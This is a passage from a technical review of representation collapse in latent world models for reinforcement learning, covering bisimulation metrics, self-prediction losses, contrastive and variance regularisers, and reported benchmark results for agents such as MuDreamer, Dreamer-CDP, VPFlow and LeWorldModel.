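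SimNorm prevents the embedding from shrinking to the zero vector, as happened in DeepMDP, but the embedding can still become constant. If the inputs to the softmax shrink towards zero, every entry in a group of eight approaches 1/8, whatever the state. SimNorm also limits the distance between two embeddings to at most $\sqrt{2}$ within each group, but it sets no minimum, so the reward, value and consistency losses still have to keep states apart.

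### MuDreamer and Dreamer-CDP

Two decoder-free versions of Dreamer provide clearer ablations. MuDreamer blocks the gradient from image reconstruction and trains its world model to predict rewards, values, actions and whether the episode continues. It also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its spread across the batch, so small differences between states do not disappear.

*MuDreamer* reports the following scores on 20 simulated control tasks, with three training runs per task. Every version still predicts reward.

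| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Full MuDreamer | 784.7 | 849.6 |
| Without value prediction | 628.8 | 745.6 |
| Without action prediction | 648.0 | 810.8 |
| Without value or action prediction | 505.4 | 493.2 |
| Without batch normalisation | 689.5 | 820.7 |

Value and action prediction both helped, and removing both hurt performance more than removing either one. Without batch normalisation, the agent's encoded features collapsed on some tasks, with their standard deviation falling to zero, even though it still predicted rewards, values and actions. This version scored at least as well as the full agent on eight of the 20 tasks, so its average score does not show how unevenly it failed across tasks.

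MuDreamer also keeps Dreamer's KL term, which pulls the encoder and the prediction towards each other. Raising the weight on pulling the encoder from 0.05 to 0.2, with a matching reduction in the weight on pulling the prediction, lowered the mean score to 603.9. The researchers found that the larger encoder weight limited how much information the latent state contained.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) adds a different loss, computed on the continuous embedding that the encoder produces for each image before Dreamer converts it into a discrete latent state. A predictor estimates the next embedding from the model's memory and the action. The loss compares this estimate with the actual embedding using cosine similarity, with a stop-gradient on the actual embedding. The method has no slow target network, but the predictor has a higher learning rate so that it can keep up with the encoder.

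They tested the agent on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, for a million steps. The Crafter score gives extra weight to achievements the agent rarely reaches.

| Version | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Reward gradient blocked | 12.7 ± 1.6 |
| Without the losses that align Dreamer's discrete states | 6.3 ± 1.9 |
| Without continuous embedding prediction | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
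| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6 |
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5 ± 1.6 |

Blocking the reward gradient is the cleaner test described above because the agent can still predict rewards and plan with them. Blocking it lowered the score by 3.5 points, while removing continuous embedding prediction lowered it by 13. In the version that scored 3.2%, the encoder was still trained to predict reward, but this did not make up for the missing loss. We can't tell from game scores whether the weaker versions collapsed or learned poor features in some other way.

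The full agent's lead over DreamerV3 was not statistically significant, and its average total reward was lower, at 9.8 against 11.7. The results show that a decoder-free model can be competitive on Crafter, and that stop-gradient prediction was the most important addition. NE-Dreamer, described in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), also uses a stop-gradient target when it predicts the next embedding, and it adds a loss that reduces redundancy between features.

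### When rewards are sparse

MuDreamer scores 7.3% on Crafter, where rewards are sparse. It predicts actions partly to help when rewards are extremely sparse, but Hauri and Zenke suggest that actions provide too weak a signal in Crafter.

The control tasks allow a closer comparison. In one, a cart has to swing a pole upright, with either frequent or sparse rewards. *MuDreamer* tested both versions with the usual plain background and with unrelated driving videos behind the cart.

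| Background and reward | DreamerV3 | MuDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, frequent | 819.1 | 823.0 |
| Plain, sparse | 792.9 | 582.0 |
| Video, frequent | 145.7 | 794.4 |
| Video, sparse | 0.3 | 0.0 |

With frequent rewards, MuDreamer performed well on video backgrounds, while DreamerV3 used its capacity to reconstruct them. With sparse rewards, MuDreamer fell behind on the plain background and failed completely on the video backgrounds. If an agent never finds a reward, its reward and value targets are constant, so these losses cannot train the encoder to represent what matters for the task. But poor exploration could produce the same score, even with a sound encoder.

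Sparse rewards did less harm when they were easy to find. With a video background, a random policy scored 53.9 on the pole-balancing task and 0.0 on the sparse swing-up task. On the balancing task, MuDreamer scored 898.7 and DreamerV3 scored 18.4. How often the agent finds a reward therefore seems to matter more than how few states provide one.

### Goals outside the training reward

An encoder that is perfect for one reward can be unsuitable for another goal. Gelada and colleagues gave an example using a version of DonutWorld with four identical tracks, where the agent starts on a random track and can't switch. The agent's position on its track affects the reward, but which track it is on does not, and the learned embedding barely changed from one track to another.

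Merging the tracks is fine for predicting reward, which doesn't depend on the track. But if a user chose a photograph of the agent on the top-left track as the goal, the latent distance to it would be close to zero at the matching position on any track. Lowering the reward and transition losses would not fix this, because the merged encoder already predicts rewards and transitions correctly. The training data would need a reward, or some other target, that depends on the track.

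*DeepMDP*, *MuDreamer* and *Dreamer-CDP* do not test whether an encoder trained on one reward can be reused for goals unrelated to that reward. The four-track result shows that the encoder can lose the distinction such a goal needs, but not how often this would cause failures in realistic tasks.

### Value prediction for many goals

One remedy is to predict value for many goals instead of one reward. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, do this with recorded trajectories, using later states as goals. The reward is −1 for each step before the goal, so the value of a goal $d$ steps away is

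$$-\frac{1 - \gamma^d}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The value network receives the embeddings of the current state and the goal, which helps prevent collapse. Suppose the robot in the four-state example can also reverse, so it can travel from the left bay to the right bay in two steps. If the goal is the right bay and both bays have the embedding $c$, the network receives the pair $(c, c)$ whether the robot is in the left bay or the right bay. It therefore cannot output the correct value for both states, which is −1.9 in the left bay and 0 in the right bay.

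This protection is incomplete because Hu and Xu train only on goals that occur later in the same trajectory. In four-track DonutWorld, no trajectory connects two tracks, so an encoder that merged the tracks would still predict every training value correctly.

VPFlow rolls its latent model forward and trains each predicted embedding to give the right value, without requiring it to match the encoding of the real future state. On 13 image-based datasets, it succeeded in 37.6% of episodes on average, compared with 27.5% for contrastive reinforcement learning, the best of the five methods without a world model.

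Hu and Xu also tried a version trained to match predicted and actual embeddings without a stop-gradient. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 0.0% and the latent prediction error dropped almost to zero, which they attribute to collapse. This version still learned values from the embeddings of real observations, so accurate value targets for many goals were not enough to counter a self-predictive loss whose target the encoder could change. Adding LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty improved results on the image tasks, but they were still worse than with value prediction alone.

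Collapse does not explain every failure in this comparison. Latent prediction lowered success from 78.4% to 28.0% on a task with numerical state measurements, where the encoder passes the measurements through unchanged and so could not have collapsed.

A goal-conditioned version of TD-MPC2 scored zero on 12 of the 13 image datasets, as did LeWorldModel and PLDM. TD-MPC2 did so even though its rewards were computed from the simulator's true state and gave partial credit on some tasks. Planning, rather than the encoder, may have caused these zeros. All three models search directly over actions. When Hu and Xu made VPFlow do the same, its average success over 30 datasets was 10.0%, compared with 28.0% without any search.

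VPFlow's embeddings are also poorly suited to a latent-distance reward. Its planner compares predicted values, and its predicted embeddings often lie far from the encodings of the states they represent. A plan that reaches the goal could therefore end with a predicted embedding outside any reasonable success threshold.

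## Why do bisimulation metrics collapse when rewards are sparse or constant?

Reward and value prediction can force two states to have different embeddings, but they don't determine how far apart those embeddings should be. A bisimulation metric does. Under this metric, two states are close if they yield similar rewards now and lead to similar states later. For a fixed policy, the distance between states $s_i$ and $s_j$ is

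$$d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W_1(d)(P_i, P_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the expected reward in $s_i$, $P_i$ is the distribution of the state that follows it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $W_1(d)$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability would have to travel to turn $P_i$ into $P_j$. If each state has only one possible successor, it is simply the distance between the two successors.

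The metric doesn't depend on wallpaper or anything else that affects neither rewards nor transitions. The values of two states under the policy also never differ by more than the distance between them.

Deep bisimulation for control (DBC), an agent from 2021, trains its encoder to reproduce this metric. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, describe its method, which amounts to four steps:

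1. Draw two stored transitions and encode their starting observations.
2. Use a learned dynamics model to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next embedding for each.
3. Add the difference between the two rewards to $\gamma$ times the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions. The sum is the target distance.
4. Update the encoder to bring the distance between the two embeddings closer to the target, with a stop-gradient on the Wasserstein term.

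DBC's policy takes the embedding as input and is trained to maximize ordinary rewards, not to reach latent goals. The consequences for latent goals below therefore follow from the metric's definition, not from tests of DBC.

### Constant rewards make every distance zero

Let $R$ be the largest difference in expected reward between any two states, and let $D$ be the largest distance under the metric, assuming that distances are bounded. The proof takes three steps:

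1. Probability never has to travel further than $D$, so the Wasserstein term is at most $D$.
2. Every distance is therefore at most $R + \gamma D$. This includes the largest one, so $D \leq R + \gamma D$.
3. Rearranging gives $D \leq R/(1-\gamma)$.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, no bisimulation distance can exceed 10. If the reward is the same in every state, this bound falls to zero, so every distance is zero. An encoder that matches the metric perfectly must then give every state the same embedding. Complete collapse is therefore the correct solution under this metric, whereas in self-prediction it is an unwanted way to lower the loss.

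The stop-gradient removes the gradient that would shrink the targets in self-prediction, but it doesn't prevent collapse in DBC, because the factor $\gamma$ makes the targets smaller anyway. With constant rewards and an accurate dynamics model, each complete round of fitting multiplies the largest distance by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that distance falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 rounds.

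The metric can collapse even if the reward is constant only under the current policy. Suppose the corridor robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching position 4, but its policy always steps left. It never earns anything, so the distance between any two of the five positions is zero. An older version of the metric takes the largest difference over all actions instead of following a policy. It would separate position 3 from position 0, because only position 3 offers an immediate reward for stepping right. But this maximum is hard to compute when actions are continuous, and an agent that has never found the reward has no data to learn the difference from.

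Collapse can also make the reward harder to find. If all states have the same embedding, the policy has to behave the same way in all of them. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that DBC's convergence proof assumes the policy keeps improving, which a collapsed metric cannot guarantee.

### Sparse rewards in a chain

Suppose that a robot moves along a chain towards a goal, one position per step. It earns 1 on entering the goal and then stays there, earning nothing more. Two states that are $n$ and $m$ steps from the goal, with $n \neq m$, earn their rewards at different times. The metric compares rewards step by step, so the two rewards add up instead of cancelling:

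$$d(n, m) = \gamma^{n-1} + \gamma^{m-1}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bisimulation distance between states 1 and 11 steps from the goal is about 1.35. The distance between states 50 and 60 steps from the goal is only about 0.008, although the states in each pair are ten steps apart. Before the robot has observed any reward, the distance estimated from its data is zero for both pairs.

The robot earns nothing more after reaching the goal, so a state $m$ steps away lies at distance $\gamma^{m-1}$ from the goal, which shrinks as $m$ grows. The table compares these distances with those in a version where the robot also earns 1 for every step it stays at the goal.

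| Steps from the goal | Distance to the goal, reward on entry only | Distance to the goal, reward for staying too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 5.22 |
| 11 | 0.35 | 6.51 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 9.94 |

When the robot is rewarded only for entering the goal, the order reverses. A success threshold of 0.5 would reject every state from one to seven steps away and accept every state further out. A latent-distance reward would encourage the robot to move away from the goal. The metric still works as designed, because a robot that has already collected its reward and one that is very far from it both expect almost no further reward.

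Rewarding the robot for staying at the goal restores the order, but gives the last state before the goal the same embedding as the goal. It also leaves distant states hard to distinguish, since the embeddings of states 50 and 60 steps away differ by only 0.04 in their distance to the goal's embedding.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also show that if transitions are deterministic and the distribution of visited states is stable over time, the average distance between two random states is their average reward difference divided by $1 - \gamma$. If 1% of visited states have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, the average distance at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 0.2, compared with an upper limit of 10. At least 60% of pairs must then lie within 0.5 of each other. In a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, the ratio between the average distance and the average reward difference settled at the predicted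 value.

### Exploding embeddings

The same training method can also make embeddings grow without limit. The proof of the upper bound assumes that next states come from the same set as current ones, but a learned dynamics model can predict embeddings outside the encoder's range. For example, if it predicts that next embeddings are 1.2 times as far apart as current ones, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ each round of fitting multiplies distances by 1.08, even with no reward. After 100 rounds, distances are about 2,200 times as large.

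Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this kind of explosion when they trained DBC on the sparse cart-pole task. They propose three changes:

- **A norm constraint** scales down embeddings and predictions that lie outside a ball whose diameter is the bound $R/(1-\gamma)$, with $R$ now the full range of possible rewards.
- **An intrinsic reward** pays the agent for transitions that its dynamics model predicts badly, up to a fixed maximum.
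- **An inverse dynamics loss** trains the encoder to retain information about the agent's actions.

The norm constraint prevents explosion but not collapse, since a constant embedding can satisfy any norm bound. The other two changes, the intrinsic reward and the inverse dynamics loss, address collapse. The intrinsic reward adds reward differences that the metric can use, but it would be zero if the encoder had already collapsed and the model predicted its constant output correctly. It can therefore help prevent complete collapse but is unlikely to reverse it. It also fades as predictions improve, so the agent has to find the real reward in time. The inverse dynamics loss does not depend on reward.

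The researchers tested these changes on cart-pole, where they shrank the rewarded range of pole angles to 1% of its usual size, and on Mountain Car, whose rewards are already sparse. Some versions added random numbers to the observations as distractions. All results came from ten random seeds.

On cart-pole, DBC struggled in every version, and the norm constraint alone improved its performance. Soft actor-critic, which uses no bisimulation metric, solved the task without distractions but failed with them. The norm constraint and intrinsic reward together solved it with and without distractions.

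On Mountain Car, every method without the intrinsic reward failed. DBC with the intrinsic reward but no norm constraint also failed. Combining the intrinsic reward with the norm constraint worked, and the inverse dynamics loss made learning faster and more stable.

The evidence for explosion is stronger than the evidence for harmful collapse. Measurements showed that the embeddings grew, and limiting their growth helped. Failure on Mountain Car is consistent with collapse, but soft actor-critic also failed there without the intrinsic reward, so better exploration could explain much of the improvement.

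On two simulated robot tasks with camera images, the modified agent outperformed DBC with and without distracting videos. DBC made no progress when the reward was sparse and the background was a video. On the running task, the modified agent did slightly worse than soft actor-critic without distractions, but learned slightly faster than soft actor-critic when distractions were present.

Weighting the reward difference and the future distance by 0.5 each also made DBC much more stable on sparse cart-pole. These weights reduce the risk of explosion but shorten the metric's horizon. In the chain, the distance between a state 5 steps from the goal and one 15 steps from it would fall from 0.88 to 0.03.

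### Distances from a noisy reward model

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, replace the observed reward difference with a predicted one. Their reward model outputs a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation for each state and action. The distance between two states then uses the expected difference between random samples from their distributions:

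$$\Delta(s_i, s_j) = \mathbb{E}\,|\hat r_i - \hat r_j|.$$

Theorem 3.3 considers a region where the true reward is always zero. If the sampled prediction has variance $\Sigma > 0$ around the true reward, the average distance between states in this region is greater than zero and at most

$$\frac{c_R}{1-c_T} \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \sqrt{\Sigma},$$

where $c_R$ and $c_T$ are the weights on the reward difference and the future distance. The theorem refers to the diameter of the region, but the proof uses the average distance between pairs.

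This guaranteed distance comes from noise, because two independent samples almost never coincide, even if their distributions are identical. Suppose the model correctly predicts a mean reward of zero everywhere, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every state. The expected difference is then $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ for every pair, and the only solution to the metric's equation puts every pair at the same distance. A state one step from the goal is as far from it as a state 50 steps away. The solution also puts each state at that distance from itself, which no encoder can reproduce.

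Training towards such a target would still push different embeddings apart, much as negatives do, so it could prevent complete collapse. But the target contains no information about which states are similar. A 50-dimensional space, the size Liang and colleagues use, can hold at most 51 points that are all equally far apart, so with more embeddings than that, the encoder could not match the target for every pair.

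The guaranteed distance may also be tiny. When the reward model's predictions are accurate, a smaller standard deviation lowers its loss, and long experience of zero reward makes accurate prediction easy. Liang and colleagues set the minimum standard deviation to 0.0001. With their settings for robot tasks, $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.97$, this minimum gives a distance of about 0.004.

Predicted rewards can also reflect real differences between states. Liang and colleagues train the model on discounted rewards over several steps, so states shortly before a reward should have higher predicted means than states far from one. They also suggest that, after a few successes, the model may predict rewards for similar transitions that have not yet earned any. Both effects would give the encoder useful information, but neither follows from the theorem or can occur before the first reward.

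Their agent, TEB, also uses the metric for an exploration bonus, based on each state's distance from an average of the current batch. They tested it on six robot-arm tasks with camera images and three random seeds. TEB had the highest peak success rate on five tasks. On pushing an object back, it reached 98.4%, compared with 65.0% for RAP, an earlier agent with a bisimulation-based encoder. On closing a box, it reached 96.8%, slightly below the 97.3% of an agent driven by prediction errors.

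To isolate the effect on the encoder, Liang and colleagues removed the bonus and compared predicted rewards with true rewards in the metric. Predicted rewards worked much better on most of the three tasks. This suggests that they improve the encoder, but it doesn't show whether the improvement comes from noise or from informative predictions. Testing a third version, with random noise of the same size in place of the predictions, would help to distinguish these explanations. TEB also explored more of several mazes than competing methods, but the agents in those mazes received their coordinates directly and trained no encoder with the bisimulation loss, so the maze results are not evidence about collapse.

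### Bisimulation without rewards

Some metrics don't need rewards because they replace the reward difference with another difference. Echchahed and Castro describe two. Action-bisimulation uses a term from an inverse dynamics model, and the policy similarity metric uses the difference between the actions the policy chooses. The fixed-point proof still applies, so all distances are zero if the replacement term is zero for every pair. For example, if the corridor policy steps right in every position, even against the end wall, the policy similarity metric merges all five positions.

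Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, drop the reward difference without replacing it. They add a small trainable encoder on top of a frozen image encoder and train it for planning with latent goals. For two states with embeddings $w$ and $w'$, and actions $a$ and $a'$, their bisimulation loss is

$$\bigl(\lVert w - w' \rVert - \gamma\,\lVert T(w,a) - T(w',a') \rVert\bigr)^2,$$

where $T$ predicts the next embedding. They argue that similar future behaviour is enough to define which states are equivalent. But without a reward difference, $R = 0$ in the proof above, and the only bounded metric that satisfies the definition is zero everywhere.

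This also affects their planning theorem, which bounds the difference in planning cost between two starting states by a multiple of the bisimulation distance between them. If the metric is just the original definition without rewards, that distance is always zero. The theorem then implies that every starting state has the same cost, but a useful planner needs those costs to differ.

In practice, other parts of the training prevent this collapse. Toso and colleagues recognise that a constant encoder minimises the bisimulation loss, and add variance and covariance penalties based on VICReg. They found that most of the variance in the frozen encoder's features lay along one direction, which mainly represented the background and layout. Their modified penalty therefore requires a minimum variance in every direction except the one with the most variance.

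The modified penalty may also account for much of the encoder's ability to ignore backgrounds. After 50 passes through the data with ordinary VICReg, the embeddings still separated identical states with different backgrounds. These embeddings were closer together after 40 more passes with the modified penalty. The bisimulation loss was active throughout both stages, but the longer training may also have contributed to the change.

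Toso and colleagues compared their model with DINO-WM, which plans directly on the frozen features. They trained both models with the normal background, then tested them on 50 start-goal pairs in each of six scenes: the normal one, four with changed backgrounds, and one with moving distractors. PointMaze is a navigation task. They trained the Push-T models on only 1,000 samples.

| Task and model | Success in the normal scene | Average relative drop in the other scenes |
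|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% |
| PointMaze, bisimulation encoder | 78% | −3.1% |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 48% | 47.6% |
| Push-T, bisimulation encoder | 36% | 7.8% |

The negative drop is probably noise, since a success rate near 78% has a standard error of about 6 points with 50 episodes. The planner usually reached the goal in PointMaze using the bisimulation encoder's latent distances, so the encoder had not collapsed. On Push-T, the encoder did worse than DINO-WM in the normal scene but better on average in the others, at about 33% against 25%.

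To support dropping rewards, Toso and colleagues report that a reward predictor's error fell almost to zero early in training on the navigation task. They conclude that reward adds little to what the transitions already provide. But the error would also fall this way if the reward were almost constant, and then reward differences could not keep states apart.

### A separate reward for each goal

A latent-goal agent could define a reward for each goal, equal to 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. The reward difference alone would then put every other state at least 1 away from the goal, so if the encoder matched the metric, no other state would count as a success at a distance threshold of 0.5. This requires a separate metric for each goal, or a single metric that takes the largest distance over all goals.

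It is difficult to decide when to give the reward. If the agent decides using its own latent distance, a collapsed encoder makes the reward 1 in every state, and the reward differences disappear again. Requiring an exact match to the recorded goal image makes the reward independent of the encoder, but then another image of the same arrangement counts as a failure. A sensor that measures the cup's position would solve both problems, but goal images are most useful when no such sensor is available.

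## Which goals are lost when the embedding collapses only in part?

A partly collapsed encoder still gives correct readings for many goals. It fails when the goal differs from other states only in features the encoder has compressed or dropped. Suppose an overhead camera photographs a cup on a table. The cup can stand at any of 25 positions $(x, y)$, where $x$ and $y$ each run from 0 to 4. The lighting $L$ also varies from 0 to 4, independently of the cup. The goal is a photograph of the cup at $(4, 4)$, and the success threshold is 0.5. The table below compares three encoders.

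| Encoder | Total variance | Dimensions in use | Cup positions that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x, y)$ | 4 | 2 | 1 of 25 |
| $(1.4x, 0.1y)$ | 3.94 | 2 | 5 of 25 |
| $(x, L)$ | 4 | 2 | 5 of 25, in the same lighting as the goal |

The encoder $(1.4x, 0.1y)$ shrinks the $y$ direction. A cup at $(4, 0)$ is at a different corner of the table from the goal, but it passes the test because it is only 0.4 away in the embedding. A cup at $(3, 4)$ is 1.4 away and fails, so goals that differ in $x$ remain distinct. The collapse is hard to detect from the total variance, which is less than 2% below that of the sound encoder, or from the failure rate, since 80% of positions still fail the test.

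Checking each output's variance separately would reveal this fault, because the second output has about 200 times less variance than the first. But rotating the embedding by 45 degrees hides the fault from this check without changing the distances. Each output then has a variance of 1.97, and only their correlation of 0.99 reveals the squashed direction.

Squashing also makes prediction errors more damaging. An error of 0.2 in the predicted embedding corresponds to a seventh of a position in $x$ but two positions in $y$.

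The encoder $(x, L)$ passes every test of spread because its outputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, but it records the lighting instead of the cup's $y$ coordinate. When the lighting matches the goal's, a cup at $(4, 0)$ is at distance zero from the goal, so no threshold can distinguish that position from the goal. Under different lighting, a cup at the goal position fails the goal test.

### Why negatives leave some directions flat

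Contrastive losses prevent complete collapse, but individual directions of the embedding can still collapse. Scannell and colleagues note this problem, called dimensional collapse, and take their definition of it from a 2021 study of contrastive learning by Li Jing and co-authors.

A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose an encoder multiplies each of several uncorrelated features by its own weight $w_i$, and InfoNCE scores pairs by their negative squared distance. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of feature $i$, and $\rho_i$ its correlation between an observation and its true partner. The average squared difference in this feature is $2\sigma_i^2$ for two random observations and $2\sigma_i^2(1 - \rho_i)$ for true partners. For a large batch and small weights, the loss is therefore about

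$$L \approx \log B - \sum_i 2 w_i^2 \sigma_i^2 \rho_i.$$

Gradient descent changes each weight at a relative rate proportional to $\sigma_i^2 \rho_i$. If $\rho_i$ is negative, the weight shrinks, because enlarging the feature would push true partners apart more than random pairs. For example, if a lamp turns on or off at every step and partners are one step apart, the lamp's correlation is −1. The encoder then stops distinguishing "lamp on" from "lamp off", even though the lamp's state is perfectly predictable.

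The weights of features with positive correlations grow at different speeds. Suppose a large object's position has variance 1 and correlation 0.9, while a small object's has variance 0.25 and correlation 0.4. The small object's weight grows at one-ninth the rate, so when the large object's weight has grown 100-fold, the small object's has grown only 1.7-fold. If the large object's position is already enough to identify most partners by then, representing the small object can lower the loss only slightly.

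### When low rank harms control

Scannell and colleagues tested the effect of falling rank with iQRL, an agent whose encoder learns only from self-prediction with a slow target network. iQRL rounds its embeddings to preserve their rank. In a typical setting, each of 512 latent dimensions contains two numbers with eight possible levels each, which gives 64 possible codes per dimension. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training computes gradients as if rounding left its input unchanged.

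A rounded embedding can still collapse in principle. A constant encoder still produces a constant code, and rounding $0.1y$ in the cup example would erase what remains of the $y$ coordinate. Scannell and colleagues therefore present rounding's protection against collapse as an empirical finding.

In tests on four simulated control tasks, with five random seeds, the encoder was initialised at full rank. Its rank, tracked on batches of observations, stayed close to the maximum with rounding but fell in every task without it. Without rounding, learning also became less efficient in three of the four tasks, and in Dog Run the agent didn't learn to solve the task at all. Dog Run is demanding, with 223 numbers in each observation and 38 in each action. A version with only reward prediction, and no rounding, still lost rank and performed poorly.

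This comparison changes more than the rank, because rounding also bounds the embedding and makes it discrete, which Scannell and colleagues suspect makes complex dynamics easier to learn. Their agents pursued rewards and received numerical measurements instead of images. The experiment is therefore evidence that losing dimensions can harm control, but not that losing them produces false readings of latent goals.

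Low rank can also be harmless. Two dimensions are enough to represent the cup's position, and the Sub-JEPA results suggest fewer dimensions can even help planning when a scene has few degrees of freedom.

### Backgrounds that crowd out the robot

Features that stay the same are the easiest to predict. According to *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, Vlad Sobal and co-authors showed in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) that JEPAs can favour static backgrounds and fail to capture the state of moving objects.

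A penalty on the distribution of embeddings does not remove this preference. In LeWorldModel, backgrounds that differ between episodes can supply the variation that SIGReg requires, like the wallpaper in the earlier example. The robot and the object change within an episode, so encoding them adds prediction error. Once the backgrounds satisfy SIGReg, little in the training loss offsets that error, and static collapse follows.

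The resulting embedding has the form $z_t \approx z_B + \epsilon_t$, where $z_B$ represents the background and the much smaller $\epsilon_t$ represents everything that changes. If the current image and the goal image come from the same episode, $z_B$ cancels out of the latent distance, so the planner has to rely on the difference between two small $\epsilon$ terms. Prediction errors can easily exceed this difference.

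To isolate the effect, the researchers changed only the background in the cube task, replacing everything at least a metre from the camera with a random photograph that stayed fixed throughout the episode. LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 74% to 52%.

Probes on the frozen embeddings suggest that the encoder had lost much of the relevant information. On the original task, a small nonlinear network could recover the cube's position with an average error of 1.3 cm. With random backgrounds, the error rose to 10.5 cm, which is larger than the 4 cm the task allows for a successful placement. A plot of the embeddings also showed tight clusters, one for each episode.

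### Contrasting states within an episode

The proposed remedy adds a contrastive loss whose candidates all share one background:

1. For each frame, take the next frame and six random frames from the same episode as candidates.
2. Subtract the current embedding from the predicted next embedding and from each candidate's embedding. This gives one predicted change and seven candidate changes.
3. Convert the cosine similarities between the predicted change and the candidate changes into probabilities.
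4. Use a pretrained optical-flow network, which estimates how far each pixel has moved, to compare each candidate's motion with the motion to the true next frame. Candidates with similar motion get a higher target probability.
5. Train the model to match its probabilities to these targets.

All the candidates come from one episode, so their shared background can't identify the right one. The soft targets limit the false negatives that this sampling causes.

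The researchers also tested LIBERO-Object, a robot-arm benchmark whose scenes contain several objects. The table gives planning success in percent. SMWM and PLDM both include action prediction.

| Model | Cube | Cube, random backgrounds | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 74 | 52 | 14 |
| LeWorldModel with ordinary InfoNCE within episodes | – | 56 | 34 |
| Motion-guided loss without SIGReg | – | 58 | 14 |
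| Motion-guided loss with SIGReg | 76 | 78 | 54 |
| PLDM | 65 | 62 | 38 |
| SMWM | 84 | 78 | 40 |

Drawing negatives from the same episode was not enough on the cube task, where ordinary InfoNCE added only four points. The full gain needed both the motion-based targets and SIGReg. Action prediction also protected well. When the backgrounds changed, SMWM lost only six points and matched the motion-guided model.

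Each figure comes from 50 start–goal pairs with one evaluation seed, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. The difference between 52% and 56% could easily be noise, but the rise from 14% to 54% is too large to be explained that way. The 54% may still be slightly too high, because the researchers used the flow temperature that did best of the six they tested on LIBERO-Object under the same protocol. This setting controls how sharply the targets favour similar motion, and the other five values gave 34% to 46%.

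Both versions of the cube task count an episode as a success if the cube starts close enough to its goal, so some of LeWorldModel's 52% may have required no planning. The LIBERO-Object test excludes such cases. The method assumes that the background doesn't move. Passing traffic, for example, would distort the motion comparison.

### A shared budget for variance

*Temporally Centered SIGReg Improves LeWorldModel Representations for Robot Policy Learning* (Liu, Suo and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the embedding describes change. It splits each embedding into its average over four consecutive frames and the remainder. Because SIGReg pushes the total variance in every direction towards 1, more variance in one part leaves less for the other. The prediction loss favours the average, which changes slowly.

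In a simplified calculation, the loss was lowest when the average had a variance of about 0.6 and the remainder about 0.2. The calculation overstates prediction error because it counts all variance in the remainder as error, while a model given the action can predict some of the change. But trained encoders showed a similar imbalance. In LeWorldModel, the remainder accounted for less than about a quarter of the variance.

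Liu and colleagues therefore apply SIGReg only to the remainder. An encoder that gives the four frames the same embedding now receives a large penalty, however much its embeddings differ between episodes. The encoder can represent the background without taking variance away from movement.

The change was tested by freezing each encoder and training a policy to imitate demonstrations on LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

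| SIGReg applied to | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 62.4 | 93.9 | 53.4 | 44.7 | 63.6 |
| Remainder only | 86.0 | 97.0 | 88.4 | 63.6 | 83.8 |

More varied training data did not remove the difference. The averages were 72.6% and 85.4% when one world model was trained on all 40 tasks. The identity of the demonstration also accounted for 2.5 to 6.9 times as much variance in the original encoder's embedding, and that information is of little use to a robot acting in a new episode.

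These policies did not plan with latent distances. A trained policy can amplify a faint feature, but a planner that uses Euclidean distance cannot, so static collapse might harm the planner more. The policies also received the encoder's separate outputs for small patches of the image, which SIGReg does not regularise directly, so the success rates don't measure the quality of the regularised embedding alone.

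Requiring change within four frames also leaves distant states free to share an embedding, as they do in the triangle encoder for the corridor.

### The wrong moving object

Selective loss can also affect moving objects. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. One bounced by itself, and the other moved only in response to the agent's actions. The agent had to bring the controlled ball to a target without hitting the other one.

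The researchers sampled pairs of observations and measured the rank correlation between latent distance and the distance each ball had moved. The correlation was 0.42 for the bouncing ball and −0.01 for the controlled one. The embeddings were well spread out, but the distances between them were almost useless for judging whether the controlled ball was near its target. Planning succeeded in 1.1% of episodes with goals four steps away.

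One plausible explanation is that the bouncing ball satisfies both losses more easily. It supplies variation for SIGReg, and the model can predict its path without learning what the actions do. Zhu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The remedy trains a small additional network to recover the objects' positions and sizes from the embedding, and the gradient from this task also trains the encoder. The correlation for the controlled ball rose to 0.43, and success rose to 92.4%. The additional network is unnecessary after training, but training requires information about which objects matter and where they are. The simulator supplied this information, but an object detector could supply it for real images.

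Planning can succeed even when the correlation is low. For LeWorldModel, Zhu and colleagues found correlations of 0.02 on the cube task and 0.01 on Reacher, yet it succeeded in 66.4% and 84.8% of episodes. Random pairs of observations may differ in many ways that dominate their distance, while a planner compares possible futures of the same scene. The failed plans are therefore stronger evidence than the correlation that the two-ball embedding is faulty.

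### Actions with different consequences

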